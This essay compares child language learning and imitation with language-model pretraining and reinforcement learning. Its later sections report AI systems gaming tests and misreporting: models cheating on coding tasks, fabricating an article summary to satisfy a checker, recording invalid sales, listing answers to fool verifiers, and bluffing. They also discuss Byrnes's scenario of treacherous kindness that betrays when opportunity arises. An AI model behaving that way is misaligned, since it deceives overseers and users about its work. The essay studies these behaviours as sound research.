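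Frank avoids some of these problems by asking a different question: does each new stretch of experience teach more than the one before? He used questionnaires in which the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, had repeatedly marked the words their child said. His model gives the probability that a child says a word as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + a constant

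Here δ is the difficulty of the word, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, t is the child's age in months, and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. The odds that the child says the word grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ is 1, every hour of speech counts equally, and if κ is higher, later hours count for more.

If a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is 13% with a κ of 1 and 72% with a κ of 11. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. These high values fit everyday experience. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can come home from the zoo saying "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times.

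He then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Its κ for individual words was around 1. He also trained it from scratch on each of 18 amounts of this speech, the smallest being half a million words. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the loss that could still be removed, so the model didn't become a faster learner as it learned more.

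A child's chance of saying a word and a network's surprisal at reading one are different measures. Frank partly addressed this difference by applying the network's estimation method to the children's data, and the children's values were still far higher. His figures for children also depend on parents' reports, and may reflect general improvement in speaking as well as growth in word knowledge.

Several things could cause the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, and GPT-2 doesn't mature in any comparable way. Children also learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows "cup" and sees a cup next to an unfamiliar whisk can guess which one "whisk" refers to. Large models can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but this ability normally appears only after vastly more data than a child gets. Frank's evidence shows a difference in how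 learning progresses, but doesn't establish which of these causes produces it.

### Seeing through a child's camera

Some researchers have tried to give networks the sights that children learn from. In the SAYCam project, three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early study of the recordings, reported a total of about 500 hours and trained networks on the images alone. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on the images from one child's recordings and the words that the child heard.

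Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained video models without labels on the recordings of one child from 6 to 31 months of age. The trained models could then learn to recognise types of action from a few labelled examples, and could fill in missing stretches of video. Orhan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose learning method may be able to acquire important parts of a child's understanding of events without much built-in knowledge.

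This is evidence against the view that a network needs elaborate innate structure to make sense of what a child sees, but it is easy to overstate. The models needed labels before they could name an action, whereas the child learned from people who talked while things were happening. The recordings also reflect the child's own choices. The camera points at the dog because the child turned to look at it, so a network benefits from the child's curiosity without needing any curiosity of its own.

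In other ways the network is at a disadvantage. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses 194 hours of recordings from one child, made between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Assuming 12 waking hours a day, that is about 2% of what the child saw. The labelled test pictures cover only 26 categories of object, all from that child's surroundings, a tiny part of what a child of that age recognises.

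BabyView is a larger collection, with more than 800 hours of high-resolution video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trained two standard kinds of model on it, one that learns to match pictures with words and one that produces text about a picture. This lets researchers compare different methods on the same infant data, which earlier tests rarely allowed. But BabyView has only about 26 hours of video per child on average, so a network trained on all of it learns from a small part of each child's life.

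### Evolution and ghosts

Unlike a child at birth, an untrained network is nearly blank. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks pretraining makes up for this. In his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". His example is the zebra, which can run within minutes of birth. That is too little time to learn by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on huge numbers of documents so that it doesn't start reinforcement learning from scratch.

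Karpathy told an interviewer, "We're doing training by imitation of humans" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In another passage, quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*, he calls language models ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He doesn't claim that they resemble animals, but he thinks developers could and should make them more animal-like over time.

Pretraining resembles evolution in one respect, since both leave a learner able to learn from far less experience than it would otherwise need. A pretrained network can learn a new task from a few examples, and the network trained to imitate Minecraft players could learn from rewards that a randomly initialised network never reached.

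A child inherits far less information than a language model is trained on. A human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities and so carrying at most two bits, which comes to less than a gigabyte. The 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5, at roughly four characters each, come to about 70,000 gigabytes. Compression would shrink the text considerably, but it would still be far larger than the genome. A genome is also far too small to list the strength of every connection in a brain, so it has to supply something more like instructions for growing one. The child's experience fills in much of the rest.

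The genome contains no record of what anyone did. Evolution kept whatever helped ancestors survive and reproduce, which makes it more like reinforcement learning than imitation. It could give a baby hunger, fear and an interest in faces, but not French, a soup recipe or the words of an apology. Pretraining gives a network all three by training it to predict the words of people who already knew them.

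Pretraining therefore provides some of what evolution gives a child and much of what the child later learns, through a single process that resembles neither evolution nor childhood. This makes the analogy with child development a poor fit wherever we place the model's birth. If the model is born before pretraining, it starts with almost no inherited drives and spends its childhood reading. If pretraining comes before birth, the model starts out knowing more about how parents raise children than most parents do, and it can already discuss tax law in several languages.

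The experiments with children's data measure grammar, vocabulary and the recognition of objects and actions. They show that a network can get further on these with only as many words or pictures as a child gets than the usual practice suggests, though it learns less efficiently than a child and misses much of the meaning. The experiments don't test whether a model that learned from speech to children is kinder, more honest or more attached to anyone than one that learned from Wikipedia, so they can't settle which traits a machine would need to inherit to grow up like a person.

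Problems with the BabyLM text suggest that childlike material would not be enough. Gul and colleagues report that models trained on it sometimes produced hate speech. Later analysis found that it contained more toxic and hateful sentences, including racist and sexualised ones, than the text used to train some larger models, so the organisers released a cleaned version for 2026. Children overhear cruel remarks too, but they also see who gets hurt and how adults respond.

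## Why children copy, and why language models do

A child who overhears a cruel remark may repeat it, ignore it or decide never to talk like that. When the same remark appears in pretraining data, a language model becomes more likely to write it in a similar context. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this difference in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) to argue that pretraining copies people by a process unlike anything in a human brain, even though a child and a model may both end up sounding like the people they learned from.

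Byrnes's argument starts from the fact that a language model needs no further step to get from seeing a word to using it, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Suppose a page contains the words "the kettle is boiling". Training raises the probability that the network gives to "boiling" after "the kettle is". That probability is both a prediction about the page and the probability that the model will write "boiling" after those words when it produces text.

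People need at least two further steps to get from predicting an action to copying it. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict sights and sounds, such as the clatter when the board lands. To skateboard, they have to send commands to their own muscles, and they can't see those commands by watching. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem with Minecraft videos, which didn't record the players' key presses.

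The person also has to want to skateboard. You become more likely to try it if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pretraining has no equivalent of the second case, since training on any page makes the model more likely to produce that page's words. In Byrnes's account, the human motive may be conscious or unconscious, but it always comes ultimately from the brain's reward signals.

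Byrnes gives another example in which you watch Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. You learn that you could do the same and what would happen if you did. This makes you want to join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Most people also react socially, perhaps by feeling sorry for Ahmed or wanting to fit in with the crowd. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives. Without them, he thinks, watching other people would only teach you facts about what they do.

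Studies of children can test parts of this argument, such as whether children must learn to turn what they see into movement and whether they copy only some acts. The claim about motives is harder to test, because if a child copies something pointless, Byrnes can always suppose that copying was rewarding in some way that neither the child nor the experimenter noticed.

### Whether newborns can imitate

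To copy someone, you first have to turn what you see or hear into a matching movement. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, and *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, a 2022 review, reports that they still disagree about how people solve it. Faces are especially hard to copy, because a baby can see an adult's tongue but not its own. If newborns could copy faces anyway, they would be born with a small version of the direct link between input and output that a language model has.

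In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported that newborns can copy facial and hand gestures. Following Jean Piaget, most psychologists had thought that babies begin to copy faces at 8 to 12 months. In the first experiment, six babies aged 12 to 17 days watched an adult stick out the tongue, open the mouth, push out the lips and move the fingers in sequence. Volunteers who didn't know which gesture a baby had seen then watched videos of the babies and judged which one each was probably copying. Their judgments favoured the right gesture in all four cases.

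The adult had sometimes repeated a gesture to make sure the baby saw it, and might have gone on until the baby happened to match it. To rule this out, a second experiment had twelve babies aged 16 to 21 days suck on a dummy while they watched, and the adult removed it only after he had stopped gesturing. Over the next two and a half minutes, the babies made each gesture, sticking out the tongue or opening the mouth, more often after seeing it than after seeing the other. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that babies use a common form to represent the movements they see and those they feel themselves make.

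Nearly forty years later, a much larger study found no sign of imitation. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 babies and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. Each baby saw 11 displays, including facial expressions, hand gestures, sounds, a spoon poking out of a tube and a box opening. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face as when they saw someone stick out their tongue.

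The study also showed how a smaller experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. If Oostenbroek and colleagues had compared the tongue display only with the open mouth, as earlier researchers often did, they would have found imitation at 1 and 9 weeks. If they had compared it only with the happy face, they would have found none at any age. They tested nine gestures at four ages. In 14 of these 36 cases, babies made the matching gesture more often after seeing it than after at least one other display, but they never made it more often than after each of the ten others.

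Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in this study. For example, it tested whether newborns copied an "ee" sound, which they can't produce. The babies saw each display for 30 seconds at most, and some of them were drowsy. The critics also objected that a gesture had to beat all ten alternatives to count as imitated. If imitation were real and each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting it, a gesture would pass all ten only about 11% of the time.

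They then reanalysed the same data by comparing the tongue display with the average of the other ten. At all four ages, the babies stuck out their tongues more often after seeing the tongue display, with a Cohen's d between 0.24 and 0.40. This is a fairer test of whether the tongue display had any effect, but a weaker test of imitation. The average includes the box and the hand gestures, so babies who stuck out their tongues at any lively face could produce the same result. But that doesn't fully explain the data either, because the babies did this less when they watched a face making sounds. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) describes the reanalysis as statistically liberal.

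Combining the studies hasn't settled whether newborns imitate. In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues pooled 336 results from 26 papers and found a fairly large average effect (d = 0.68). But the results varied widely, and none of 13 differences in method explained the variation. The researchers' institution did predict the results. Some laboratories may know how to elicit imitation but have never fully described their methods. Or newborns may not imitate, and flexible choices in analysis may have produced the positive results. Davis, Redshaw and their five colleagues had all worked on the 2016 study, so they had a stake in the answer, though they present both explanations as possible.

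Even if Meltzoff and Moore are right, newborns can copy only a few gestures, whereas a language model can write any token it can read. An inborn link between seeing and moving also wouldn't explain why a baby copies at one moment and not another. So newborn imitation would weaken Byrnes's claim that people have no direct route from observation to action, but most of his argument would still hold.

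### How a child could learn to imitate

Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, took the large study as evidence that people learn to imitate rather than being born able to. A similar view is that the ability develops from both inborn and environmental influences. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at 6 to 8 months, close to Piaget's estimate.

Babbling shows how a baby might learn to imitate. A babbling baby hears the sounds it makes, so it can discover which mouth movements produce them. When it later hears an adult make one of those sounds, it already knows roughly how to make it. *Rapid learning of a phonemic discrimination in the first hours of life* puts the typical age for vocal imitation at 6 months, though it mentions a report of babies copying vowels at 20 weeks. It also notes that the melody of newborns' cries depends on the language their mothers speak, which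 may be an early attempt at imitation.

The same could work for faces. A baby who smiles at a parent often gets a smile back, and can connect the feeling of smiling with the sight of a smile. OpenAI's network learned to infer the missing key presses in Minecraft videos in much the same way, except that a baby produces its own training examples by moving.

A language model has no correspondence problem with text, because it reads and writes the same set of tokens. It can therefore copy a sentence the first time it encounters it, while a baby needs months of practice before it can copy "mama". If Heyes is right, childhood imitation depends on a great deal of earlier learning that isn't imitation.

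### Which acts infants copy

By their first birthday, many children can copy an unfamiliar act they have only watched. In the best-known test, Meltzoff (1988) leaned forward and pressed a lamp with his forehead to light it while 14-month-olds watched. A week later, almost 70% of them used their foreheads too, while none of the children who hadn't seen him did (described in Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*).

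Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) asked why the children didn't just use their hands. Some infants saw a woman whose hands lay free on the table, and others saw a woman holding a blanket around herself with both hands. Of the infants who saw her hands free, 69% copied the forehead press, compared with 21% of those who saw her holding the blanket. The researchers proposed that infants judge whether an action was sensible. On this account, a woman with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, but a woman holding a blanket had no choice, and an infant with free hands had no need to copy her.

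If this is right, 14-month-olds copy an act only after working out what it was for, which is very different from pretraining. But the groups contained only 14 and 13 infants, and there are simpler explanations.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. They repeated both versions and got similar results: 71% of infants copied the woman when her hands were free, and 29% did when the blanket occupied them. In a third version, she wrapped herself in the blanket five minutes earlier, while she was still playing with the infant. Her hands were just as occupied when she pressed the lamp, yet 73% of the infants copied her. If infants had been judging whether the action was sensible, the extra time should have made it more obvious why she wasn't using her hands, and fewer of them should have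 copied her.

Heimann and colleagues found no difference in how often children copied a forehead press when the demonstrator's hands were free and when they were covered. They tested 30 children with an average age of 16.6 months in a laboratory, and 33 with an average age of 13.3 months at home or at day care. Half of the first group and 42% of the second copied the action from memory, while about 5% of children who hadn't seen it pressed with their foreheads. The experimenters gave no hints about why the hands were covered, which may have affected the result, and with such small groups the study could have missed a modest difference.

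A third explanation is that infants copy more when the adult's posture matches their own, since an infant who leans forward usually puts its hands on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj dispute the experiment behind this idea in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012). Heimann and colleagues also describe later work in which infants copied most when the adult looked at and spoke to them, as if she were teaching.

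These experiments only partly support Byrnes. They confirm that watching an act doesn't automatically lead an infant to perform it, since roughly half the children in the 2017 study never tried the forehead press. But they don't show that these children held back because they didn't want to copy. An infant who was staring at the blanket may not have taken in the act, and one who leaned less steadily may have found it hard to do.

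A more direct test of the skateboarding example would keep the act the same and change who performs it. Some evidence of this kind comes from adults. Davis and colleagues cite research showing that people imitate those they like, and that they often do so without noticing. The first finding fits Byrnes's account well. The second fits only if people can be motivated to copy someone's posture without being aware of it, which Byrnes accepts.

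### Why children copy useless steps

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose. Suppose an adult taps the top of a box twice with a stick, opens a door in its side and takes out a sweet. The tapping doesn't help open the door, but a child who wants the sweet may well tap first.

Horner and Whiten (2005) showed demonstrations like this to young chimpanzees and to three- and four-year-old children. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless steps as well as the useful ones. When it was transparent and they could see that the tapping achieved nothing, they mostly skipped it, while the children mostly kept tapping. According to Davis and colleagues, great apes in general tend to reproduce a result, whereas children tend to reproduce the particular actions.

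Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first praised the children for pointing out which actions were silly and unnecessary. The children still copied such actions afterwards, even when the researchers asked them not to. Lyons and colleagues argued that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be part of how an object works. Other psychologists think children copy to fit in, or because they take the demonstration as a lesson in how people do things.

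On either explanation, the child copies to achieve a goal, though reproducing an action without knowing what it contributes can make children look more like language models than chimpanzees do. If Lyons and colleagues are right, the child wants the sweet and wrongly believes that tapping helps. If the social explanation is right, the child wants to do things the way other people do them. In pretraining, a model reproduces the tapping because it was in the training text, and it would also reproduce a description of how to break the box if the text contained one.

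Byrnes holds that copying serves a goal and that innate social drives motivate it. The social explanation fits both claims. The other needs only an ordinary desire for sweets and a mistaken belief, so it supports the first claim but not the second.

### Sutton and Patel

Richard Sutton goes much further than Byrnes. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he denied that children learn by imitation at all. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes around without anyone showing them how. An infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it has no examples of the muscle movements needed to produce it.

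Sutton claims more broadly that animals don't learn from examples of desired behaviour. He recognises two basic processes, learning to predict what happens next and learning by trial and error which actions work. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called it an exception that theories shouldn't rest on. Squirrels don't go to school, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

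Patel replied by citing Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture accumulates. Someone living in the Arctic can't work out how to hunt a seal by reasoning alone. They have to make the bait, find the animal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and a mistake at any stage may ruin the rest. Past generations found methods that work, often without understanding why. A young hunter therefore has to copy older ones first and can make small changes later.

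Henrich's account also gives a reason for copying useless steps. A novice learning to prepare a dangerous food can't tell which steps remove the poison, and someone who skips whatever looks pointless may die. Copying everything wastes only a little effort. A child who copies useless taps on a box is following the same policy in a case where it doesn't help.

Sutton said he saw cultural learning the same way, but considered it a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction. By this point they disagreed more about how much imitation matters than about whether people do it. Sutton wants to explain what people share with other animals, while Patel wants to explain why people, unlike squirrels, can make semiconductors.

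The child studies support a narrow version of Sutton's claim. Nobody gives an infant examples of muscle commands, and an infant probably has to discover many of them by moving. Sutton is also probably right about the first six months, because the evidence for newborn imitation is weak. But his statement that psychologists recognise nothing like imitation, except perhaps in extreme cases, is wrong about older infants. In the 2017 study, the laboratory group watched an adult press a lamp with the forehead and waited about half an hour without touching the lamp. Half of the group then pressed it with their own foreheads. They had no chance to learn the act by trial and error, and children who hadn't seen it almost never tried it.

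The same evidence supports Patel's view that children learn a lot by imitation, but not his suggestion that they start with it. It also doesn't show that childhood is much like pretraining. Henrich's young hunter copies others in order to eat, and can judge whether the copying was good enough by whether it leads to catching seals. Pretraining only compares a model's predictions with the actual next token.

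### Is imitation a form of reinforcement?

In the interview, Patel suggested that predicting the next token is "very short-horizon RL". The model predicts a token, compares it with the real one and adjusts, much as a child tries to say a word and gets it wrong. He later argued more generally that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other.

The mathematics partly supports him. In both imitation and simple reinforcement learning, a training step can raise the log probability of an action by an amount that depends on a weight. Imitation uses the demonstrator's action and a weight that is always 1, while simple reinforcement learning uses the learner's own action, weighted by the reward it received. A developer can mix the two, or give more weight to demonstrations that turned out well.

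But the choice of reward makes a large difference. Suppose the model draws a token x with probability q(x), and earns one point if it matches the token on the page, which is x with probability p(x). Then

expected reward = Σ p(x) q(x)

In the earlier example, 70% of writers answer A and 30% answer B. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the model should always answer A. Pretraining leads it to answer A 70% of the time, which would earn only 0.58 points. For the reward to favour the same behaviour as pretraining, it has to be the log probability that the model gave to the real token. This reward is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, and it no longer depends on which token the model guessed.

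Imitation is also faster than learning from reward. Reward can only strengthen what the learner already does, as the Minecraft experiments showed, whereas in pretraining the model sees the right token straight away. Childhood imitation is similar in this respect, since a child who watches somebody press a lamp with their forehead also sees what to do straight away.

Sutton would still object that the training text continues the same way whatever the model predicts. When a child mispronounces "milk", the parent may look puzzled, laugh or bring the wrong thing, and what the child learns depends on the response.

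### Copying and inventing

Cultural learning needs invention as well as imitation, since someone has to make each improvement before others can copy it. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are best understood as a way of passing on what people already know, like writing or libraries, and that children are also good at finding out new things.

One study tested children, adults and language models with problems about tools. Suppose you have to draw a circle without a compass, and you can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot is more useful because you can trace around its base. Children aged three to seven and adults usually picked the useful object. The language models did well when they only had to say which objects belong together, but most did clearly worse than the children when they had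 to solve the problem.

We would expect this from a system that learned mainly which words occur near each other. However, the tests used models from 2023, the best of which already came fairly close to the children, so the results are weak evidence of what models in 2026 can do. A correct answer from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the teapot problem has since appeared in published text. A better test would use unpublished problems and let the model try things and see what happens, as a child with a teapot can.

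Byrnes's claim is about where a model's behaviour comes from, and it doesn't depend on models being bad at invention. A network that copies people directly might learn to combine what they know in ways that none of them did, but it would still get its aims, if it had any, from those people or from later training.

### Understanding people without copying them

People copy others only when they want to, so they can learn everything about someone's conduct without adopting it. A bullied child often understands bullies very well, and can predict what they will say, recognise what they enjoy about bullying, and use this knowledge to avoid them. Byrnes points out that understanding other minds doesn't make people kind either, since hunters and soldiers also predict what their targets will do.

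Pretraining doesn't separate understanding from doing in this way. When a model gets better at predicting what a bully says, it gets better at writing it. It also learns to predict when people will copy each other and when they will refuse, because text contains characters who take up a hobby because a friend has and others who give one up because an enemy has started it. A base model can therefore reproduce people's selectivity about whom they copy without being selective itself. For example, it can write about someone who hates skateboarding because of who does it as easily as it can write the skateboarder.

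Later training could supply the selectivity that pretraining lacks. On the persona selection account, later training favours one of the many characters the network can simulate. Byrnes similarly describes it as favouring some behaviours from pretraining over others. As a rough example, he imagines a model's chance of proving a hard theorem rising from 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained network to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI preferences, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and all the later training by 300.

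He estimates that imitation accounts for 99% of why current models act competently. Counting factors of ten in his example gives about 95%, and he admits he partly made up the numbers. This way of counting also makes later training look minor, although few people would pay for a model that proved the theorem once in a thousand attempts. Still, it helps explain how so little training can change a model's conduct so much, if the conduct was already available.

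A finished assistant resembles a child in one important way: for many practical purposes, it can understand a behaviour without copying it, which pretraining alone did not achieve. It can explain how a con artist gains someone's trust and decline to use those methods, so its knowledge of con artists no longer determines how it behaves.

A child can dislike a bully from the start and never practise bullying, whereas a language model first learns to produce the bully's words, and developers then make them less likely in the assistant's replies. The model keeps the ability, and narrow training can bring the behaviour back. Models trained on insecure code, for example, began to praise dictators. People can also fall back into conduct they had rejected, but we wouldn't expect a gentle programmer to turn cruel after a few weeks of writing insecure code.

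Developers decide which replies a language model should favour, whereas a child's own likes and dislikes partly determine whom it copies. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because parents and friends shape those likes and dislikes, and a child doesn't choose its innate drives. But a child's existing drives and preferences can lead it to reject an example. An untrained network has none, and it is uncertain whether a trained assistant does. One test would be to train an assistant on examples of cruelty presented as normal and see whether it learns them more slowly than equally unfamiliar examples of kindness. But slower learning might only mean that earlier training had made cruel replies improbable.

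The directness of pretraining also has an advantage. When someone is kind, we usually assume they aren't pretending as part of a ruthless plan, because most people have social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself. Byrnes thinks a similar assumption is reasonable for models that get most of their behaviour by copying people, since kindness in human text is seldom the first step of a betrayal. He doesn't extend it to systems that get their behaviour mainly from reward. A model can learn to act kindly from people without having the drives that make them kind, so how long it keeps doing so depends on what later training rewards.

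## What reinforcement learning does to imitated behaviour

Reward can wipe out much of what a model learned from people, even when it measures exactly what people want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained only to maximise reward should end up writing only the highest-scoring text. If one joke about a parrot scored 9.1 and every other joke scored 9.0 or less, the model would tell the parrot joke every time. Real training may stop well before this point, but models trained this way have become less fluent or less varied in tasks from translation to writing code.

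The usual remedy is the one that stopped the Minecraft player from losing its later skills, a penalty for moving away from the model that imitates people. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the imitating model, π is the model in training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number β sets how much extra reward the model must earn to justify a given departure. The best possible policy under this objective is

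π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for the text x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is Bayesian updating, with the imitating model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the imitating model cheats on 0.1% of coding tasks, and cheating earns one point more than honest work. If the strength of the penalty, β, is 1, the weight on cheating grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the trained model cheats about 0.27% of the time. If β is reduced to 0.1 and the reward and imitating model stay the same, the weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained model cheats about 96% of the time.

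The formula also shows that if two behaviours earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. A model that answers a disputed question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will keep doing so if both answers earn the same reward.

### Why the penalty may not hold

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model tied closely to an imitator of decent people won't necessarily behave decently.

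Pretraining makes D(people‖imitator) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do. It can also give some probability to things people never do. Suppose no person would cheat in the way described above, and the imitator's 0.1% chance of doing so is an error. This error adds only 0.001 to the pretraining loss. But with β at 0.1, reinforcement learning makes the model cheat 96% of the time. The penalty for the change is about 0.64 points, less than the 0.96 points of reward it brings.

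Errors like this are hard to avoid in new situations, because a good predictor with no data on how people act in them can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator will assign some probability to simple ways of getting a very high reward, whatever its demonstrators were like. Suppose the imitator gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to people behaving in some ruthless way after an unprecedented event. A model can then behave that way from that point on, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. This limit doesn't grow with time, so in a long enough task the extra reward can easily outweigh the penalty for diverging.

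More human data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the proof shows that they keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run, and an agent capable enough to find the dangerous strategies. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. They trained a language model, Mixtral, with reward and a penalty, and found that the trained model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical way to test it.

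### How much of the model comes from imitation

Byrnes estimates that imitation supplies 99% of a model's competence, which seems to leave little room for reward to do harm. His theorem example can be measured in bits, each of which doubles a probability. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, and later training about 8.

Byrnes gives another reason for the estimate in *Foom & Doom 2*. Training on human or AI preferences uses far less computation than pretraining. Training on checkable answers uses more, but he thinks most of that computation goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the network. He adds that his estimate might stop being true if developers greatly expand this kind of training.

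However, bits are a poor measure of influence on character. In the cheating example, raising the rate of cheating from 0.1% to 96% takes about 10 bits, only 6% of the bits in Byrnes's example. Most of what pretraining supplies, such as grammar and mathematics, is equally useful to an honest character and a dishonest one. So even if Byrnes is right about where a model's skills come from, later training could still determine how the model uses them.

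### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects reward to change models for the worse. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three parts: kindness that lasts, kindness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. Lasting kindness is much more common than the treacherous kind, as it is in human text.

Training on human preferences mostly removes the grumpy and incoherent replies. It can't separate lasting kindness from treacherous kindness, because they look the same to whoever gives the reward. Suppose 60% of the model's behaviour is lasting kindness at the start, 2% is treacherous kindness and 38% is everything else. If training removes the 38%, lasting kindness rises to about 97% and treacherous kindness to about 3%. The ratio is still 30 to 1, as the formula predicts for behaviours with equal rewards.

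Rewarding success at tasks can change this ratio. If the treacherous sort earns 0.3 points more, perhaps because it is willing to fake a result, and β is 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of 20 and it makes up 40% of the kind behaviour. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate at which developers trade trustworthiness for competence. He expects them to improve the rate by fixing training tasks that a model can pass by lying or cheating, but doesn't know whether they can avoid losing any trustworthiness at all.

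Byrnes's forecast assumes that treachery gets more reward than honest work during training. Developers could avoid this by designing tasks where cheating never increases reward, but they would have to find every way to cheat before the model does. Byrnes also thinks an agent could do almost any task better if it secretly gathered more resources. His evidence was thin when he wrote, and some of it came from heavy users who reported that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

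### Models before and after reward

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers and users didn't intend. In one, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. A script checks only that each answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

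They compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later version exploited the tasks more often, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding problems, so the models may have learned tricks specific to coding. The increase in the other settings suggests that some of the tendency carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

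The smallest increase was in the Olmo pair. Before its reinforcement learning, the Olmo model had learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models that had been through reinforcement learning themselves. It may have picked up their habits along with their reasoning. Imitation can therefore pass on the effects of reward, and will do so more often as developers train models on text written by other models.

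Some earlier models were also too weak to cheat in the harder settings, so part of the increase reflects greater ability to cheat, not greater willingness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from cheating that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces. Telling the models not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate for nearly all of them, but not to zero.

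Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a less blatant shortcut. They asked models to work out a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each train instead, which satisfied the checker without giving a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without such training didn't do this. The two groups of models differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about reward than comparing two versions of the same model.

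None of this shows that the models became less human. Salespeople sometimes record invalid sales to reach a quota, and students make up answers. Without data from people doing the same tasks, we can't tell whether training moved the models away from human behaviour or towards the behaviour of people under pressure. In Psych-201, post-trained models predicted people's choices slightly worse, which is better evidence of a move away from human behaviour, though it concerns choices in experiments and not honesty.

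### When reward teaches bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when reward makes a model dishonest. In one task, a small model has to judge whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input, and it earns r points if the program fails on that input. If it answers "correct", it earns b points without any check, so it always gets those points when it bluffs by calling a buggy program correct.

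Let p be the share of the model's proposed inputs that work, r the reward for an input that works, and b the reward for a bluff. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so a simple prediction is that the model will stay honest when pr/b is greater than 1. One of the models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If r is 1, this predicts that the model will stay honest when b is 0.6, where the ratio is about 1.2, and learn to bluff when b is 0.8, where the ratio is about 0.92.

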